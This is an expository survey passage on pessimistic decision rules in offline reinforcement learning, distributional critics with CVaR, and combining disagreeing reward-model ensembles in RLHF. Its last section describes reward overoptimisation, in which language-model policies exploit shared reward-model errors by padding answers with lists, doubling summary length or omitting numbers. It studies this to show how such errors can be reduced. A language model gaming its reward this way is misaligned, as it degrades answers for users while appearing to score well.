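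Xiao and colleagues also argue that conditions favourable to pessimism are more common than those favourable to optimism. Suppose a random half of ten actions has unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Pessimism then has a better regret bound than optimism for at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose that half. With two actions, it is guaranteed a better bound in only one of the two cases. This calculation compares upper bounds, but simulations of actual regret gave a similar result. With two actions, each rule was best in half of the cases, and with many actions, pessimism was best in nearly all of them.

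Real datasets don't cover actions at random, though. If skilled people collected the data, they probably took good actions often, and this strengthens the case for pessimism. If the records come from an organisation that almost always kept the default, a better alternative may appear only a few times, as in the right column of the table.

### The criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is nearly the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another rule that also has a near-optimal worst case. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions. A rule biased towards one action does extremely well on the problem where that action is better, but no single rule can do that well on both problems.

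The theorem is about the ratio of two rules' regrets, which can be large even when both regrets are tiny. In the proof's construction with 100 observations of each action, one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the neutral rule picks the wrong one in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. A biased rule can make this error far rarer still, but with no practical benefit. The theorem shows that no rule is best in every case, but the table above is better evidence that the choice of rule matters.

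Xiao and colleagues divide the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. They then compare the rules by the worst case of this ratio. For the pessimistic rule, the ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations. For the neutral and optimistic rules, it exceeds that rate by an unbounded factor on some sequences of datasets.

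In the example, 1/√n can serve as a rough measure of difficulty. In the left column of the table, the neutral rule loses about 1 and the difficulty is 0.1, so the ratio of loss to difficulty is about 10. In the right column, the pessimistic rule also loses about 1, but the difficulty is 1, so the ratio is about 1. Under this criterion, missing a good action therefore counts for less when the action has few records than when it has many.

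This agrees with Jin and colleagues' theorem, which also measures losses against how well the data cover the best policy. Neither result shows that pessimism earns the most reward on average. A designer who thinks missing a rarely tried improvement is as bad as falling for a lucky estimate has no reason to accept the division. Xiao and colleagues present their criterion as a characterisation of pessimism, and say it helps when the data are good for predicting the value of the best choice.

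### Conservative Q-learning

The penalty in pessimistic value iteration is hard to calculate for a large neural network, because it has to bound the network's error in every state. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, by Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), instead made the Bellman update more conservative, and showed that in some settings this finds approximately the best policy within the region the data cover. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the most widely known practical method. It trains a critic, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, and adds a term to the usual loss to keep the critic's values low.

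In its common form, the extra term for each state is

α × [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions].

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the values of the actions the critic rates highly. The subtracted average pushes the values of the recorded actions back up, so an action that never appears in the data is only pushed down. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. It is unrelated to the Hurwicz weight and to the α of Xiao and colleagues.

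A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a critic stores a separate value for each action and otherwise minimises half the squared error. Its value for an action settles at

Q = target − α(p/d − 1).

Here d is the action's share of the records in that state, and p is its share of the total when we add up exp Q over all actions. Suppose 90% of the records show the default and 10% show one alternative. The two actions have equal Q when p is 0.5 for both, which requires the alternative's target to be higher by

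α(0.5/0.1 − 0.5/0.9) ≈ 4.4α.

With α = 0.1, the alternative must be better by more than 0.44 before the policy selects it.

The number of records doesn't appear in this formula, so the alternative has the same handicap after 100,000 observations as after 10, unless the designer lowers α. The margin subtracted in a lower confidence bound would have shrunk by a factor of 100. As α becomes very large, the policy selects the most common action in the data, which is often the default.

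*A Tutorial* (2025) describes conservative Q-learning as one of the best-performing offline algorithms, but notes that its penalty term can push value estimates far from the truth even when the resulting policy has a guarantee. Other methods avoid an explicit penalty by restricting the critic to actions found in the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that this restriction is equivalent to planning in a robust MDP with a particular uncertainty set, so it is another form of worst-case planning.

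### How much pessimism is too much?

Recent experiments suggest that a large penalty often compensates for a poor critic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a conservative penalty with targets that follow recorded trajectories over several steps, which makes the critic less dependent on its own estimates. The paper reports high performance on 22 of 29 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On simulated walking tasks, its method kept its performance when the penalty weight α was small, while ordinary conservative Q-learning did not. A more accurate critic can therefore be trained with a smaller penalty, so a value of α tuned for one algorithm may be too high for another.

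How the penalty is distributed across situations can matter more than its size. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) studies tasks with symmetries, such as a robot arm that must reach targets in any direction. Rotating the whole scene should rotate the best movement without otherwise changing it. The paper proves that if the penalty respects this symmetry, a policy can generalise optimally even when the penalty is arbitrarily large. A dataset that covers some directions better than others can break the symmetry, because equivalent situations then receive different penalties. Experiments with a simulated arm used rotated copies of the data to counter this, for conservative Q-learning and one other algorithm. The most effective version added a loss for inconsistent outputs across rotated copies of the same situation.

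Excess pessimism does more harm if the policy continues to learn after the offline stage. The paper on Peng's Q(λ) reports that policies trained with conservative Q-learning lost performance when they switched to an online algorithm, and that a larger penalty weight α made the drop worse. Another method, Cal-QL, avoided the drop but then improved much more slowly. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that more conservative offline training of a language model led it to exploit a learned reward more during later online training. However, the study tested only three levels of conservatism, and three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six.

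Tuning the penalty is easier in a benchmark than in practice, because researchers can run each candidate policy in a simulator and keep the value of α that performs best. A hospital with only past records can't test a policy without using it on patients. It could estimate each policy's performance from the same records, but choosing the highest estimate would bring back the optimizer's curse.

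## What does a critic that learns a whole distribution add?

The penalties in the previous section adjust an estimate of one number, the expected return. A distributional critic estimates how likely each possible return is, so a designer can use rules that depend on more than the mean, such as one based only on the worst tenth of outcomes. But learning the distribution doesn't by itself make a policy cautious, and the distribution usually describes only one of the two kinds of uncertainty.

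### The distributional Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation relates averages. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the averaging and wrote

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′),

where Z is the random return, R the random reward, and S′ and A′ the next state and action. The equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose an action earns 1 and leads to a state whose return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the action's return is 1 or 10 with equal probability. An ordinary critic would learn only the mean, 5.5.

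Bellemare and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, repeated use of this equation converges to the true distribution. If the policy changes during learning, the means still converge but the distributions may not. In one example, the learner chooses between a certain 0 and a bet that wins or loses 1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so some tie-breaking rules make the policy switch between them forever, and the estimated distribution switches too. This matters only if the designer cares about more than the mean, for example because they want to avoid the bet.

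### Categorical and quantile critics

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so a critic has to approximate it. C51, from the same paper, learns a probability for each of 51 fixed returns. In the experiments, these returns ranged from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. A target between two of them divides its probability between the two, so a target of 2.1 gives 75% to 2.0 and 25% to 2.4, which keeps the mean at 2.1. The critic then trains like a classifier, by minimising −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where mᵢ are the target's probabilities and pᵢ the critic's. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that algorithms of this type can converge when they learn from samples. Because the range is fixed, a loss of 50 counts as a loss of 10.

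Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fixed the probabilities and let the returns move. With five quantiles, the critic estimates the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and each stands for a fifth of the outcomes. If θ is the estimate for quantile τ and y is an observed return, the quantile loss is

τ(y − θ) if y ≥ θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y < θ.

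For τ = 0.1, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size. The average loss is therefore smallest when a tenth of returns fall below the estimate θ. Each gradient step raises θ by τ times the step size if the return was higher than θ, and lowers it by (1 − τ) times the step size if the return was lower.

In this example, a lottery pays +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the default is worth 0. All five estimates start at 0, and the step size is 1. The table shows the estimates after one loss followed by one win.

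| Quantile τ | Start | After a return of −10 | After a return of +10 | After many returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 10 |

An estimate between −10 and 10 moves by τ − 0.4 on average, so the first two estimates fall to about −10 and the others rise to about 10. The final estimates average 2, the lottery's true mean. For decisions with several steps, y is the next reward plus γ times one of the quantile estimates for the next state.

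A critic that learns too few quantiles can miss a rare, large loss. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. The 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles all equal 1, so a critic that learns only those five estimates a mean of 1, when the true mean is −4.05. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles in their main experiments, the lowest at the 0.25th percentile.

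### Why the policy often stays the same

Both algorithms still choose the action with the highest mean. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares an ordinary learner with a distributional one that starts with the same means and sees the same experience. It proves that if the critics store a separate entry for each state and action, several standard distributional updates keep the two critics' means identical, so both learners prefer the same actions throughout. For a categorical critic, this holds only if its range covers every possible return.

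With neural networks, the results do differ. On 57 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues report a median score of 178% of a human baseline for C51, compared with 79% for DQN, the ordinary deep-learning critic it builds on. The best quantile critic of Dabney and colleagues reached 211%. All three choose actions by their estimated mean return, so these gains come from better learning rather than from treating risk differently. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several causes, including more stable targets and training the network on many related predictions. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* concludes that C51's good performance can't be due only to a loss that is easier to minimise. Lyle and colleagues found that when distributional and ordinary critics perform differently, the distributional one can do worse.

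### What conditional value at risk measures

To make the policy cautious, a designer has to change how it scores the distribution. A popular choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction c of outcomes. At c = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as c approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the lottery, any c up to 0.4 includes only losses, so the CVaR is −10. For a larger c,

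CVaR = [0.4 × (−10) + (c − 0.4) × 10]/c = 10 − 8/c.

| Score | Value for the lottery | Choice against a default of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | lottery |
| Median | 10 | lottery |
| Probability of a gain | 0.6 | lottery, if more than half is enough |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −10 | default |
| CVaR, worst 50% | −6 | default |
| CVaR, worst 90% | 1.1 | lottery |

The median and the probability of a gain don't depend on the size of the loss. If the lottery could lose 1,000 instead of 10, its mean would fall to −394, but these two scores wouldn't change. CVaR falls as the loss grows, but it can be unaffected by the size of the gain. For any c up to 0.4, raising the prize from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change CVaR. This is a milder form of the earlier objection to maximin.

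Two common definitions of CVaR give different values for this lottery. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the mean of all returns at or below the c-quantile. At c = 0.5 that quantile is 10, so the mean covers every outcome and equals 2. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average of the quantiles from 0 to c, which gives the −6 in the table. The definitions agree for continuous returns, but a designer with a few discrete outcomes should use the second.

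CVaR is also a worst-case rule over a set of probabilities. It equals the lowest mean an adversary can produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/c. At c = 0.5, the adversary can double the chance of a loss from 0.4 to 0.8, and the mean becomes 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6. Choosing c therefore fixes the size of the set, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms left open.

In a task with several steps, the best choice can depend on the rewards so far. Suppose a learner first receives −20 or 0 with equal probability and can then take the lottery or decline it. Over the worst 75% of outcomes, always declining gives a CVaR of −13.3 and always accepting gives −14. The best policy accepts after −20 and declines after 0, for a CVaR of −12. After a loss of 20, every possible total is in the worst 75%, so only the lottery's mean matters, and it is positive. Bastani and colleagues prove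 that for CVaR and similar objectives, a policy needs only the current state and the total reward so far. A critic that applies CVaR separately at each step, without this total, can't find the best policy in this example.

### A known lottery and an unknown constant

We can compare the lottery with a machine that always pays the same amount, either +10 or −10. Nobody knows which, but given the evidence, +10 has a probability of 0.6. For a single trial, the two have the same distribution of payoffs, so they have the same mean, median and CVaR.

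They differ greatly over 100 trials. The lottery's total has a mean of 200, a standard deviation of about 98, and about a 1.7% chance of being negative. Even the worst 10% of totals average about 27, so a learner that applies this CVaR to the whole series accepts the lottery, although it would decline a single trial. The machine's total is 1,000 with probability 0.6 and −1,000 with probability 0.4, so repetition doesn't reduce the risk.

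But one trial reveals what the machine pays. A learner that stops after a loss ends with 1,000 or −10, an average of 596. With the option to stop, a learner that maximises CVaR tries the machine for any c above about 0.404, compared with 0.8 for a single trial. At c = 0.1 it still declines, because the worst 10% of outcomes are all losses of 10. A learner with a low enough c can therefore reject even a cheap and very informative experiment.

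### What return quantiles leave out

Return quantiles describe only aleatoric uncertainty, and Bellemare and colleagues say that their distribution doesn't measure uncertainty about the environment. After many trials, a quantile critic still predicts both +10 and −10 for the lottery, while its quantiles for a machine that pays +10 are all close to 10. Before an action has been tried, the critic's quantiles reflect the network's starting weights and what it has learned from similar actions, so a narrow spread is no evidence that the action is safe.

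An ensemble can represent epistemic uncertainty through disagreement between its critics. A posterior, a probability distribution over possible models that the learner updates as data arrive, can do the same. The total variance divides into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the critics + variance between their means.

The payoff of a single trial has a variance of 96 in both cases. For the lottery, well-trained critics predict the same distribution, so all of the variance is within each critic's prediction. For the untried machine, 60% of the critics in an ideal ensemble predict +10 with certainty and the rest predict −10 with certainty, so all of the variance is between critics. Real ensembles can be far from this ideal, as Young's results in the first section show.

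The learner's observations also affect the division. Suppose the training data come from many machines, 60% of which always pay +10, and the learner can't tell them apart. A quantile critic then learns the same distribution as for the lottery, although any one machine is predictable after one trial. Bellemare and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pong, where the exact timing of a reward depends on information that isn't on the screen. Their critic predicted two separate peaks for the return.

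Designers can combine the two kinds of uncertainty in different ways. Robust planning uses the worst mean across the candidate models. It values the lottery at 2 and the machine at −10, so it accepts only the lottery. Rigter considers this natural when a policy will run many times. He also proposes including the learner's beliefs about the model in its state and applying CVaR to the total return. This covers both kinds of uncertainty and accounts for what the learner will discover, as in the calculation with the option to stop.

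### Truncated quantile critics

A distributional critic can also reduce the overestimation caused by the optimizer's curse. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, trained five critics with 25 quantiles each. For every Bellman target, their method pools the 125 estimates for the next state and action, then drops the highest, typically about 8%. If one critic badly overestimates, most of the dropped values will be its own. Taking the lowest estimate among several critics gives coarser control, because the only way to adjust it is to add or remove a whole critic.

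Truncation is meant to correct errors, not to avoid risk, and the policy maximises the mean of all the quantiles. But the critics learn from truncated targets, so the method is still slightly biased against random outcomes. If the lottery comes at the next step, dropping the top 8% of its outcomes lowers its estimated value from 2 to 1.3, even when every critic is accurate. The lower value is the lottery's CVaR at c = 0.92, whereas a guaranteed return would lose nothing.

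Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the method on five simulated walking and running tasks. On the hardest, with a humanoid body, it averaged 9,540 over ten runs, compared with 7,760 for soft actor-critic, the algorithm it extends. They used separate test runs to choose how many quantiles to drop from each critic for each task. The best number was five for one task, two for three others, and zero for HalfCheetah. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that the method is sensitive to this number. Since the method dropped no quantiles on HalfCheetah, its large gain there must come from its larger networks, quantile representation or extra critics.

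### Blindness to success

Training for CVaR can fail even when CVaR is the right objective. The usual method runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction c, and adjusts the policy to do better in episodes like those. With 400 episodes and c = 0.05, it learns from only 20. Bastani and colleagues' upper bound on regret for a different, exploratory algorithm grows as 1/c, so it is 20 times as large at c = 0.05 as at c = 1, where CVaR equals the mean.

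Greenberg and colleagues identified a worse problem, which they call blindness to success. If the policy tries a good strategy, the method discards the resulting episodes because their returns are high. Each episode it keeps affects the policy in proportion to R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the estimated c-quantile. If all the kept episodes have the same low return, R − q is zero for each and learning stops.

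They prove that this can be almost impossible to escape. Suppose a share b of the policy's episodes has the same lowest return, where b is greater than c. With N episodes per batch, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n × e^(−2N(b − c)²).

With N = 400, c = 0.05 and b = 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million.

Their main experiment used a maze with a short route and a long route to a target worth 16. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route demands a payment that averages 32, which lowers that route's mean return by 6.4. The short route still has the higher mean, but the long route has the better CVaR at c = 0.05.

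At the start of training, about 70% of episodes took the short route and 10% the long one. The standard CVaR method learned to avoid the guard, and the long route's share rose to as much as 50%. But no long-route episode was ever among the worst 5%. After about ten training steps, the worst 5% in most batches were all episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target and had a return of −32. The final policy never reached the target.

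Distributional critics had the same problem, as the test results show.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Quantile critic, using the mean | 3 | −73 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Quantile critic, CVaR only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| Quantile critic, CVaR in training and acting | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The fourth method is also flawed because it learns return distributions for a policy that maximises the mean, but uses them to choose actions for a different policy.

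CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, starts with c = 1 so that the learner trains on successful episodes, then gradually lowers c to its target. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with a guard who imposes a large penalty, and gives the extra samples less weight to correct for this. Neither change was enough alone. With only the gradual reduction, the learner settled on the short route before it became cautious enough, and later no longer tried the long one. With only the extra sampling, it still ignored successful episodes. Greenberg and colleagues call the environment's conditions epistemic, but under the definitions used here a guard's random appearance is aleatoric.

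The remedy also worked in two other simulations, both with c = 0.01. In a driving task, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines, and the standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR. In a task of allocating servers to user requests, the standard CVaR method always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR normally used five and added more when demand rose. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the standard CVaR method's, and its average cost was 33% lower. Its average cost was only 7% higher than that of ordinary training.

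CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, and someone must choose which ones to vary. A simulator can make guards or sudden braking more common, but a learner with a fixed dataset can only give more weight to the difficult episodes it already has.

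## How should a language model be trained when its reward models disagree?

The critics in the previous section learned from rewards from the environment. A language model usually has no such reward, so developers train it on the scores of a reward model, which can be wrong. If several reward models score the same response differently, the developer has a set-valued target and needs a rule for turning the set into one number.

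### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people who compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model then learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that predicts these choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1/(1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

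A response that scores 1 point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%.

The developer next trains the language model, which is now the policy π, to produce high-scoring responses. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?*, the usual objective also keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, typically the same language model before this stage:

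average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

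Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a detailed answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The best policy gives the detailed answer 15% of the time if β = 4, 45% if β = 1, and 99.7% if β = 0.25. The reference model acts as a default, and the policy moves far from it only when the difference in scores is large relative to β. But the penalty does not depend on how reliable the scores are. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a developer wants the policy to move away from the reference model when the improvement is certain.

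### Overoptimisation

If training continues long enough, the reward model's score often keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this overoptimisation as the regime where raising the reward model's score strictly lowers the true reward. The cause resembles the optimizer's curse, because training a policy to score highly also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

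Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model instead of paying people to judge every response. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores while tracking the policy's gold score. They found that larger reward models and more data reduce overoptimisation but do not remove it.

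If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold score roughly follows

d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 and is back where it started at d = 7.4. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

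### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

A developer can train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- Mean: the average score.
- Minimum: the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

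Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2, and the variance is 2.56. With λ = 0.5, the mean minus λ times the variance is −0.08. If every reward model gives an alternative response a score of 0, the disputed response ranks above it by the mean but below it by the minimum or the variance-penalised mean.

Averaging the reward models' scores gives limited protection against their errors, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough that the policy learns to produce that response. Using the minimum score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

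Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Their main ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the data. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

One set of tests used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest combined score, with n up to 12,500. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero, so the shapes of the curves are more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as n increased when the mean rule was used, but not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

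The other tests used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance much more. The policy also exploited disagreement between the reward models. With noisy labels, the variance between them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

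### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models per task, giving 25 per task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But two that came from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

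This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the response selected by best-of-n sampling above the reference model's response 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model. This rose to 87.3% when the selection used the mean score of five reward models that shared their initial training, and to 90% with five that did not. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on these data also scored the ensembles higher, but its scores showed more overoptimisation during RLHF.

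All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded some of the same errors, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. After training on helpfulness scores, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data because the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

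A calculation in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. If any constant error for a whole prompt is the same in every model, then

error variance of the mean score = σ²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J

expected disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J,

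where disagreement means the variance of the scores around their average. The two amounts always add up to σ². With five models and σ² = 1, independent errors give the mean an error variance of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. With a correlation of 0.9, the error variance is 0.92 and the disagreement only 0.08. The variance penalty is therefore smallest when the mean is least reliable.

Adding reward models doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number would leave an error variance of 0.9. A developer also can't find the shared error by examining the scores, because if every reward model scores lists 1 point too high, the scores are the same as if lists really were 1 point better. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a test that checks whether an answer is correct.

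### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward as a random quantity and derive a pessimistic score from it. Suppose the possible rewards r₁, r₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …. An imaginary adversary can replace these with other probabilities q, but must pay β times the KL divergence between q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

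min over q of [Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)].

Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the q's add up to one, gives

qᵢ = pᵢe^(−rᵢ/β) / Σ pⱼe^(−rⱼ/β).

The adversary thus shifts probability towards low rewards. When we substitute these values into the total, the rewards cancel and leave

effective reward = −β log Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢ/β).

For an ensemble, each member has the same probability, so the sum is the average of e^(−r/β). In the example with eight scores of 2 and two of −2, the adversary at β = 1 raises the combined probability of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected reward to −1.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives an effective reward of −0.46.

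| β | Mean | Variance formula | Effective reward | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | −3.92 | −1.60 | −2 |

The three ensemble rules correspond to different values of β or to an approximation. When β is very large, changing the probabilities costs so much that the adversary leaves them alone, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the sum, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. Between these limits, we can expand the logarithm in powers of 1/β:

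effective reward = mean − variance/(2β) + …

The first two terms are the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). They are exact if the rewards are normally distributed, because all later terms are then zero.

The scores in the example are far from normally distributed, and at β = 0.25 the variance formula gives −3.92, below every score in the ensemble. It would therefore rank this response below one that all ten reward models score at −2, even though no model scores this response below −2. This can't happen with the effective reward, because it never falls below the lowest score and raising any member's score can only increase it. Hahami and colleagues point out that the approximation can be too pessimistic at small β, but they still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the later terms. With five members, even the variance estimate has a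 typical relative error of about 71%.

Small ensembles can also miss a possibility altogether. If a fifth of all reward models trained this way would score a response at −2, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing none of them. Every rule then gives the response a score of 2.

The choice of rule matters most when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model gives the disputed response 10% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that every reward model scores at 0. At β = 4, the best policy gives the disputed response 13% of the time when trained on the mean and 12% when trained on the effective reward. At β = 0.25, it does so 93% of the time with the mean and 0.02% with the effective reward.

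This comparison uses the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity but note that the two have different roles, so a developer could set them separately. The mathematics doesn't require pessimism. A second derivation in the same paper, based on Bayesian inference, reverses the signs and gives β log Σ pᵢe^(rᵢ/β), which rewards uncertainty. In the example, this equals 1.78 at β = 1, above the mean of 1.2. A developer therefore needs a separate reason to choose the pessimistic version, such as the tendency of training to exploit errors.

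### Why only differences between responses matter

Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy. Adding C(x) multiplies each response's unnormalized probability by e^(C(x)/β) and multiplies the normalizer Z(x) by the same factor, so the two cancel. Training should therefore ignore uncertainty about a constant shared by all the responses to a prompt and take into account only uncertainty about the differences between their scores.

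Comparisons can't reveal such a constant either, since the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. The reward models in an ensemble may therefore have different constants for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the minimum and median of the models' scores are then meaningless.

Suppose two reward models score responses A and B as follows:

| | Response A | Response B |
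|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1 |

If we add 10 to both of model 1's scores, model 2's scores are always the lower ones, and the minimum rule selects B. If we add 10 to both of model 2's scores, model 1's are lower, and the rule selects A. Neither change affects which response either model scores higher or by how much. The variance penalty with λ = 0.1 and the effective reward at β = 1 switch in the same way. Only the mean is unaffected, favouring A by 1 in every case.

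The constants are a problem only when members disagree on the differences between responses, because the constants then influence which member counts as the worst case. If all members agree on those differences, every rule produces the same differences.

Developers can remove arbitrary constants before combining the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. Another method subtracts each reward model's average score for the prompt. In the example, this gives A and B scores of 1.5 and −1.5 from model 1, and −0.5 and 0.5 from model 2, so A has the higher minimum score and is selected.

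The choice of zero still affects the result, as it did for the detour and the shortcut. If we measure scores relative to B instead, A gets 3 from one model and −1 from the other, so B has the higher minimum. For a language model, the average score of the reference model's responses is a natural zero because the KL penalty already penalises departures from that model.

### Does pessimistic training improve results?

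*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged but multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score. The policy can then move freely towards responses with reliable scores but incurs a larger penalty for favouring the others.

They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. One combination used GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, with a larger reward model to judge true quality. The average true reward was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 with PPO, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 5% of the policies trained with the new method did worse than the reference model, compared with 29% of those trained with PPO.

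The average reward was also about the same in the other six combinations, and fewer policies did worse than the reference model. But in three of them, the share of policies that did worse fell by only five to seven percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues report these differences as significant, but a standard test with 80 policies per method can't distinguish them from chance. Multiplying the KL penalty by the variance also changes the penalty's overall strength, which may explain part of the benefit.

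Those six combinations used interval-valued targets. A prompted language model gave each text a lower and an upper score, and the policy trained on a random value between them. The researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint, so the experiments can only show how the method handles noise around that midpoint, not whether the midpoint was the right target.

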